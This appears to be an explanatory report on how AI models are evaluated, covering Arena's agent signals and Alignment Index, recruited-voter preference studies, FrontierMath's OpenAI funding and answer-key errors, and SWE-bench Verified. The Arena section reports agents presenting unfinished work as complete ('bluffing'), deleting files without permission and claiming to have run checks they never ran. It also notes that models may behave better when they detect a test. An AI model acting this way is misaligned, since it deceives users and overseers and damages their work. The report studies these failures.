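| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer's log |

Arena assigns models to sessions at random and estimates each model's effect on each signal:

net improvement of a model = its average result − the average result of all models, each counted equally

If three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks, the average is 50%, and their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model that completes 30% is added, the average falls to 45% and the first model's net improvement rises to +15, although the model itself has not changed. On 13 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a net improvement of 12.19% in Arena's overall ranking. That figure describes its lead over the 48 other models listed that day, so it can't be compared directly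 with a figure from another month.

Random assignment is a strength because a model can get easier tasks only by chance. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Each model had worked on a different, non-random part of the data, so Zhang warns that comparisons between the models are unreliable.

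Randomisation makes a comparison fair only if all the sessions count, and some of Arena's signals can be measured only in sessions where a particular event occurs. Bash recovery, for instance, requires a failed command. A careless model that makes many trivial errors and fixes them at once could get a better recovery score than a careful model that fails only on the hardest commands, which take several attempts to fix.

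Users who don't click cause a similar problem. Suppose model A succeeds in 800 of 1,000 sessions and model B in 700. Dissatisfied users of both click "disapprove" 30% of the time. Satisfied users click "approve" 10% of the time with B, but only 5% with A, because A works so quickly that they take the result and leave. A then has 40 approvals and 60 disapprovals, while B has 70 and 90. B's approval rate is 44% and A's is 40%, even though A succeeded more often. Arena could survey a random sample of users who left without clicking to check whether satisfied users behave this differently from one model to another.

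Arena must also choose how to combine the signals. It originally averaged them, and in November 2026 it updated the signals and introduced an index. Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on 22 November with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet came first with 1,346 points and Fable second with 1,338. Fable's lead in the index must therefore come from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and the reliability of its commands. For someone who cares only about finished tasks, the two models are almost level, but the median task cost $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable.

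Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who asks for a program and sees it run once may click "approve" without noticing that the agent skipped the security checks. When users judge one agent's work instead of two answers side by side, they have nothing to compare it with, so a convincing bluff may count as a success.

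### The Alignment Index

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, the same day as its new funding. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and is meant to measure how well they act as people intend. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index covers three kinds of failure: doing things the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

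Arena also reported that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had never performed. This is some evidence that it is willing to embarrass the companies that pay it, although those companies probably care more about their rank than about criticism of the whole industry.

The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model, which is too few to detect small differences in rare failures. In Zhang's study, agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions. If two models had rates of 2.0% and 2.4% over 3,300 sessions each, the 95% interval around the difference would extend about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the data could not show which model was better.

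Reading all the sessions at ten minutes each would take people 15,000 hours, so AI models probably do most of the grading. Arena's own research gives a reason for caution, because it reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That study concerned preferences, and a judge with this bias may still recognise that a file was deleted. But if the judge comes from one of the ranked providers, readers need to know which one, and whether human graders or another company's judge would reach the same verdicts.

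Even an impartial judge can distort the results when failures are rare. If a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good sessions, a model that fails in 2% of sessions would have a measured failure rate of about 2.6%, and more than a third of its flagged sessions would be false alarms. A model that fails in 1% of sessions would have a measured rate of about 1.8%. The first model fails twice as often as the second, but its rate on the index would be only about 1.4 times as high.

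The name is also broader than the three failures. If a fraudster asks an agent to write convincing messages to pensioners, and the agent does what the fraudster intended and reports honestly on its work, it harms other people without committing any of the three.

Arena tests this kind of behaviour separately. On 3 December 2026 it published a preview of a safety ranking for AI agents, described in 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse. It ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet, and other AI models graded the results. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

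Over five attempts at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rate to 68.3%. Five attempts would produce more failures than one even if a model's resistance stayed the same, and nobody argued with the models between runs, so the increases do not establish 凤凰网's interpretation that repeated requests weaken resistance. If MiniMax's model had an independent 44.2% chance of complying with each request on each run, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. The actual figure is much lower, so the model must refuse some requests consistently and comply with others often.

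The preview left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next with the same method. Open-weight models are a practical place to start because anyone can run them without the provider's cooperation. Arena argued in its October funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model realises it is being tested, and this ranking faces the same objection. An agent that notices it has no internet access may behave better than it would with a real user's email account.

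## Preference studies with recruited and vetted voters

Arena's voters are anonymous visitors to its site, so nobody knows how closely their tastes match those of other AI users. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the voters themselves. They may recruit a panel that resembles a whole population, or experts who can notice errors most visitors would miss.

### HUMAINE: a panel recruited by age, ethnicity and politics

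Prolific is a company that recruits people for paid online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by three of its employees (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Prolific recruited ten American and twelve British groups, each defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A person who belonged to several groups could take part once for each.

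Participants chose their own topic, and each message went to two anonymous models at once. They had to send at least three messages before judging the models. An AI model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings (under 1.6% of participants).

Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on four qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner. The researchers derived the four qualities from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 scales, grouping scales whose ratings rose and fell together. The results did not support some of the distinctions they had planned. For example, the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1, which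 suggests that participants treated the two as one quality.

HUMAINE's statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to include ties and differences between groups:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of three adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. The number ν sets how common ties are. If a voter likes both models equally, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. When a group has cast few votes, the statistical model pulls that group's adjustments towards zero so that a few odd votes are not mistaken for a group preference.

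Because Prolific recruited groups of similar size, small minorities have a larger share of the votes than of the population. The researchers correct for this by weighting each group's adjustment by its share of adults in census data. If a group makes up 4% of adults and 15% of the panel, its adjustment gets a weight of 4%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek-V3 came second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Other models' ranks varied with the quality being judged. Grok 3, for example, came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The paper is inconsistent about which model came first for style, listing Gemini in one place and DeepSeek in another.

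Only 10% of the votes for overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, but people also have little basis for judging safety from a chat about football or cooking. Petrova and colleagues conclude that testing these qualities requires conversations designed to reveal them.

### When the mix of voters decides the winner

Suppose students prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, while pensioners prefer B in 60%. If students cast a share s of the votes, A's overall share is 0.7s + 0.4(1 − s), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.3s. A therefore wins whenever students cast more than a third of the votes:

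| Students' share of votes | A's share of wins | Result on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | B leads by 49 points |
| 33.3% | 50% | Level |
| 50% | 55% | A leads by 35 points |
| 90% | 67% | A leads by 123 points |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. We can use census weights to identify the row that describes the whole population, but a university choosing a model for its students should pick A regardless of those weights.

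In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more with voters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this is noise, but the groups were of similar size, so noise should affect all three figures about equally and can hardly explain why the figure for age is about twice the others.

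Prolific later reported, with data up to June 2026, that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. This is compatible with the changes in rank, because demographic groups can disagree about which of two close models is better even when group membership barely predicts how a person will vote. For example, if young voters prefer model A in 55% of comparisons and an equal number of older voters prefer model B in 55%, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders, but age explains only 1% of the variance in the votes (0.05² divided by 0.25).

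Language may divide Arena's own voters too. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. Disagreement over a typical pair is smaller. In one of the five pairs, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but groups writing in languages other than English liked Gemini much more. The researchers propose replacing the single winner with a small set of models that together serve every group reasonably well, and their method chose four models on the Arena data.

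### Differences between individual users

People of the same age and background can also want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

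Each user cast too few votes to support that conclusion. The average user had asked about 59 questions, or roughly six battles for each of the 20 models. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if all the users had identical tastes. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also comes from the same people and the same votes, so it must reflect the methods. Researchers could split each user's votes in half and check whether the halves produce similar rankings.

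In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas used 128,317 English-language Arena battles to estimate how widely tastes vary across all users, rather than ranking models separately for each user. Their equation predicts a vote from each answer's accuracy (as scored by an AI judge), its style, the model, the prompt and the user's tastes. Accuracy mattered most, but an estimated 16% of users gave it no weight. The average user slightly preferred answers with a table, but 42% preferred answers without one.

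The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from these estimates and compared ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite. This is the study's clearest evidence that one ranking hides differences between users.

For most users, though, the loss from using the top model seems small. Giving everyone their own favourite model would beat Gemini in only 55% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 65% when the simulation generated all ten answers and picked one to suit both the prompt and the user, but was 54% when it chose using only the prompt. Much of the increase came from having ten answers to choose from, since choosing among ten answers from Gemini alone won 61% of the time. Telling Gemini what the user liked won 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts.

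No real users voted on any of these choices. The Arena data also link few battles to the same voter, so the study can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood. Someone who wants long answers in the morning and short ones at night would look like two users with opposite tastes. If much of the variation comes from such changes, Fradkin and colleagues overestimate what a platform could gain by learning a user's preferences.

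### SciArena: researchers judging answers about research

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited researchers as voters because a panel that resembles the population would struggle to judge an answer about RNA molecules. The project is a collaboration between Yale, New York University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It began with 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The site is also open to the public, whose votes count if they agree to the terms and pass checks for abnormal voting.

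A voter asks a question about the scientific literature, and the platform retrieves up to 30 passages from papers. Two models receive the same passages and write long answers with citations. The platform removes bold text, bullet points and similar formatting before the voter compares the answers. It accepts only models that are already public, which rules out the private testing on Arena that the 2025 audit criticised.

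The researchers gave 400 of the comparisons to a second expert from a similar field. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76 (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Experts who repeated their own comparisons after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time. These results show good reliability, though experts who share a bias would also agree with one another.

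Three of the authors also checked 150 votes from the public. They could assess 133 of these, and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They knew how each person had voted, which may have made them more lenient.

The best evidence that vetting matters is how voters treat citations. SciArena's voters favoured answers whose citations supported the claims (a coefficient of 0.155) and penalised answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradictory (−0.154). On Search Arena, where the public votes on models that search the web, the corresponding coefficients were 0.29 and 0.27, so voters there rewarded even irrelevant citations. Answer length also influenced votes less on SciArena (0.141, compared with about 0.25 on Arena). Some of that difference may come from SciArena's uniform format and shared sources rather than its voters' expertise.

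OpenAI's o3 led the overall ranking in January 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro was first in healthcare and Claude Opus 4.1 in the humanities and social sciences. The evidence for these differences between disciplines is weak, because Gemini 3 Pro had only 215 comparisons across all four disciplines, an average of about 54 each. Its nine-point lead over o3 in healthcare could easily be due to chance.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vetted their voters more closely for *LitReview Arena*. They matched 105 researchers to topics in their own fields and asked for five separate judgments on each pair of literature reviews. People wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems from 2025 won only 23% of decisive comparisons against these. The human-written reviews give readers a fixed point of reference, which Arena scores lack.

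### DSArena: users judging reports on their own data

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, let people bring their own problems. A user uploads a data set and a request, such as predicting house prices, and picks one model. The platform adds a second model, and both produce a full report. The user then votes without knowing which model wrote which report. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The study describes no checks on the users' expertise, but people who bring their own data usually know what they want to find out.

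Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval: 73 to 196). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, but the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting and the GPT-5.6 models at a high one, so the ranking probably understates Gemini's ability.

Of the voters who gave reasons, 61% called the winning report more complete, 49% more accurate and 32% better for its charts. The researchers also compared nine measurable features, controlling for which models were competing. If two reports were otherwise evenly matched, one with a standard deviation more figures than its rival would win about 63% of the time. The same advantage in tables or running time gave a win rate of about 61%. Extra words made no clear difference. The preference for longer runs may be exaggerated, because impatient users sometimes stopped the slower model and probably never voted.

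Nobody measured whether two people would agree about the same pair of reports, so DSArena's reliability is unknown. The researchers instead compared users' votes with the choices of three AI judges, and each judge agreed with the users 66% to 67% of the time. In 37 comparisons, the judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. Users chose the report rated more correct in only 15 of these (41%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time.

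This suggests, but does not establish, that good charts can outweigh errors. With 37 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 56%. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so their votes would naturally favour that report. A statistician could test this more fairly by checking the 37 pairs without seeing the votes.

### Cost, realism and independence

HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour, and a typical task took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in wages. The study's roughly 24,000 comparisons therefore cost about £54,000, excluding any spending on the models. At that rate, the 4,600 direct votes needed to separate two models 10 points apart would cost over £10,000. Arena's visitors vote without pay because they get free use of the models.

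| Ranking | Voters | Funding or support | Are the votes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Anyone who visits | Investors and customers, including model providers | Partly |
| HUMAINE | Paid adults in the US and UK | Prolific | Yes |
| SciArena | Trained researchers and screened public users | US defence agency DARPA, Google, a US research computing programme and Microsoft | Yes |
| DSArena | People with their own data to analyse | None named | No link given |

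HUMAINE is the most representative of the four, but only for two countries, and its weights do not correct for education or income. People who sign up for paid studies may also be more comfortable with computers than most. HUMAINE's conversations are less realistic in one respect, because participants had to come up with a topic to earn their fee and may not have needed the answer. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and only 2% were requests for technical help, whereas about 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues studied concerned programming and software. A software company could therefore learn more from Arena, despite its unrepresentative voters.

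Expert panels are small, and their confidence intervals are often too narrow because the usual calculation treats every vote as a separate opinion. If SciArena's 102 original researchers cast even half of the 20,832 votes, they averaged about 100 each. One researcher's preference for long introductions would then count about 100 times.

Studies that choose their voters can still have conflicts of interest. Prolific sells human feedback for training and testing AI and lists Google among its clients. A Google model came first in HUMAINE. Google also helped to fund SciArena, where its best model came fourth. The Allen Institute helped to build SciArena and has a model that ranks 29th of 38. None of this is evidence of bias. Outsiders can recompute both rankings from the published votes. This would expose scoring errors, but not unfair choices about which models to include or how to run them.

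## FrontierMath: a mathematics test paid for and partly owned by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems with definite answers, so a computer can mark it without the voters that Arena needs. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI released the test in November 2024 and reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of it. Six weeks later OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for its new model o3, and on the same day the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

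### How the mathematicians built it

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem had to be new and have an answer that a computer could check, such as a very large whole number or a matrix, with less than a 1% chance of guessing that answer (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Other experts then checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguities. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

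The original 300 problems form Tiers 1 to 3, which range from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems for doctoral students. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these 50, each condensing the result of a small research project lasting several weeks into one question, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

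A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution. It gets one point if the solution is right and doesn't have to prove anything, which leaves room for shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A FrontierMath score therefore measures how often a model reaches the right answer to a hard problem, which is only part of doing research mathematics.

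### What the contract gave OpenAI

Epoch approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them.
- It can see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50.
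- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly as the sponsor.

OpenAI therefore could not block publication of a bad score, which protects readers from the sponsor publishing only favorable results. But it controlled when the public learned of its role, and rivals needed its consent to get the same access.

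Epoch has also taken money from xAI, which paid for the evaluation of its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch still published the model's poor score, 2% on Tier 4, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which discloses the payment next to the result and adds that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement.

### From the launch to the apology

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. Epoch then added a sentence to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not say there that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

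Many of the mathematicians still didn't know. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set that allowed Epoch to check results independently. Epoch then published its clarification of the contract.

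But the holdout set was not finished yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it owned, and nobody outside the company had checked the 25.2%.

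The released o3 scored lower when Epoch later tested it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 came third in Epoch's results and that the best model, also from OpenAI, scored between 15% and 19%. Epoch says the gap may be because OpenAI used more computing time or better supporting software, or because the two tests used different numbers of problems (180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's). The lower score therefore does not show that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems.

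Scores on the holdout set would have been more informative, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, noted that they did not seem to be public. It also warned that the 290-problem set Epoch had labelled "private" was not the holdout set. OpenAI could read all 290 of those problems, although the public could not.

### Training, development and consent

The most obvious worry is that OpenAI could deliberately contaminate the test by training a model on the problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI promised not to, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

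OpenAI could also benefit from FrontierMath without training on its problems. Suppose its researchers try 20 training methods, run FrontierMath on each resulting model, and keep the method with the highest score. None of the problems has entered the training data, but the test has guided the model's development. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong discussion, includes this argument. If Epoch runs the test only on new releases, the concern is small, but a company that can run it at any time might build better systems faster. The verbal promise, as The Decoder describes it, covered only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

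As with private variants on Arena, the method that scores best may be better in general or may only suit the test. Even if it is better in general, OpenAI's competitors did not have the same chance to use the test to find such a method.

The mathematicians would have grounds for complaint even if OpenAI had never looked at the problems. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most assumed that only Epoch would use them. Some were concerned about AI safety and would probably have refused to contribute if they had known that an AI company would have exclusive access. Many did not know that an AI company was paying. The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch acknowledges that it could still have told contributors that much.

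Epoch promised to contact the contributors individually and to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part. This helps future contributors more than the original contributors, who could not take back problems OpenAI already owned.

### What the holdout set can reveal

Tier 4 offers the clearest check on whether OpenAI's access helped its models. Two of its 50 problems are public. OpenAI can see 28 of the others with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the remaining 20 completely.

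Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro from late 2025. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. These were 5 of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and 3 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). If access had given the model an advantage, it should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see, so this result gives no sign of one.

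But eight solved problems are too few to rule out an advantage from OpenAI's access. GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 visible problems and five of the 20 held-out ones. If the eight had fallen at random among the 48, five or more would have been held-out problems about 18% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in solve rates runs from 37 percentage points in favour of the held-out problems to 7 points in favour of the visible ones, which is equivalent to two of the 28 visible problems. OpenAI's access could have accounted for two of the three visible problems solved if the held-out problems were somewhat easier for GPT-5 Pro.

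A comparison of this size was likely to detect only a very large advantage from access. If the model's true success rate on held-out problems was 15%, access would have had to raise its rate on the visible ones to about 50% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Epoch repeated the comparison in 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
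| Problems OpenAI can read | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can read | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Score on the held-out set | 42% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The 95% interval runs from about 5 points lower to 25 points higher, so the gap could be due to chance or reflect a considerable advantage. This comparison is also less strict than the one in Tier 4, because OpenAI can read the other 53 problems too and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

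In Tier 4 the model did 30 points better on the held-out problems. Epoch says that neither difference is statistically significant, although the Tier 4 gap comes close (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07). If the gap is real, it is most likely because the held-out problems are easier, in which case the raw comparison would understate any advantage from access. Epoch could correct for this by running the same comparison on models from companies that have never seen the problems. If a Google model did 30 points better on the held-out set and an OpenAI model only 10 points better, OpenAI's access would be a plausible explanation for the difference.

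Google has shown that a system can do well on Tier 4 without its developers having access to the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system for mathematical research that solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither. The system could use unlimited computing power, so its 48% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%.

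No holdout set stays completely secret, because testing a model means sending the problems to whoever runs it. For this reason, Epoch tested one DeepSeek model through another company's servers.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

All these comparisons used a test that had far more errors than Epoch had thought. In January 2026 Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems, one with a fault in the grading program and one with a fault in the question. 量子位 reports that OpenAI then found more errors than expected while running the test. Epoch began its own audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was higher:

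| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before 12 June 2026 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems afterwards | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The second reviews in 2024 had suggested an error rate of about 5%. Perhaps those reviewers mostly read the problem writers' solutions. A reviewer can easily follow a long argument and miss a mistake that they would find by solving the problem independently.

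As in the invented tax test, a wrong answer key lowers the scores of strong models most. If the old key was wrong for all 19 of the faulty Tier 4 problems, and all 19 were among the 48 used for scoring, a perfect model would have scored only 29 out of 48, or 60%. The 23 problems that Google's system solved would then be 79% of the 29 it could have got credit for. This is an upper limit on the effect, because some of the errors may have been less serious.

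Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found in late 2025 that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that even endless repeated runs would not bring the total to 70%. The errors in the answer key probably lowered that estimate.

Even one error can change the models' ranking. Each problem in the old Tier 4 was worth about two percentage points, and GPT-5 Pro had scored just one problem higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. When Epoch repaired the grading program for one problem in January, the credit went to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, so the faulty test had understated OpenAI's results on that problem.

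The June revision's effect on the ranking is harder to determine. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the new one, but the rise reflects both a better model and a better test. On the corrected version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. (量子位 reports 90.2% for Fable 5, a difference of one problem.) Whether Anthropic's model would also have led on the old version depends on which faulty problems each model answered correctly, so finding out would require scoring the same models on both versions.

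### Whether secrecy delayed the corrections

For most of the problems, only Epoch, the mathematicians it had hired and OpenAI could compare the question with the solution. Epoch could not send the set to other specialists or to a rival company without OpenAI's written permission. More readers would probably have found some of the errors sooner. Access to the solutions seems to have helped, since OpenAI had them and noticed the errors before the companies that didn't.

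However, one of the ten public problems from Tiers 1–3 also contained an error. Several models had been answering the question correctly as printed, but their answer differed from the one in the key. Epoch corrected the problem only in January 2026, about 11 months after the date in the public set's name. Checking a problem can take a specialist days, and few people will do this for free. When Epoch launched the test, no available model was good enough to screen hundreds of research problems. Publishing the problems might therefore have helped less than one would expect, and it would have exposed all of them to contamination.

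An independent panel with access to all the solutions would have avoided that trade-off. It would also need to be independent of the sponsor, because a company that sees the answer key has more reason to report errors that cost it points than errors that help it. Epoch's audit addressed this by screening every problem instead of correcting only those OpenAI complained about.

### Saturation and the current disclosure

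In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. When the tier launched 14 months earlier, the highest score was about 5%, and Epoch had suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

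OpenAI's access can hardly explain this score. Epoch still withholds part of the test from OpenAI, and a model that missed only one of the 41 problems missed at most one of those held out. Anthropic's models reached 87.8% without any access. But high scores on both the shared and held-out problems cannot rule out that OpenAI used the test to guide development, since a method that improves a model's mathematics would raise both scores.

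Epoch's newer tests avoid some of these difficulties by using problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open questions from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68. The test has no answer key that a sponsor could own, that Epoch could withhold or that could be wrong, although someone could still translate a question into Lean incorrectly.

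FrontierMath's current page says that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The statement under the 2024 announcement adds that OpenAI fully owns the 300 commissioned problems and that Epoch chose the 50 withheld solutions at random. That statement still has the placeholder "XX-XX-25" where the date of the relevant version should be. Epoch's post on GPT-5.4 is a better example of disclosure because it gives the exact number of problems and solutions that OpenAI can see, and the model's scores on the held-out and visible parts.

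## SWE-bench Verified: a university coding test revised by OpenAI

SWE-bench measures how well AI models repair real software, and its tasks, tests and reference solutions are public. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and two of those researchers published a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, but eighteen months later OpenAI advised other providers to stop using it.

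### How the test judges a repair

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* by filtering about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept a change if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), and it came with tests that failed before the change and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 tasks.

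A model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It writes its own repair without seeing the tests. A computer then runs the tests that failed on the old code to check that the repair works, and a median of 51 others to check that it broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

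The project had modest academic funding from the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle. It could still produce thousands of realistic tasks because volunteers and maintainers had already written the issues, fixes and tests. But those programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and had no reason to make the tests accept anyone else's.

### The 2024 screening

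OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge how well models could work on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A test that rejects correct repairs is a problem for this purpose because it can make a model seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a review of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks by 93 Python developers. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI removed any task that received a single rating of 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total once other faults were included. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many long tasks as it could, but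 only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour.

The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. This was partly because the new test had easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks estimated to take a similar amount of time, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

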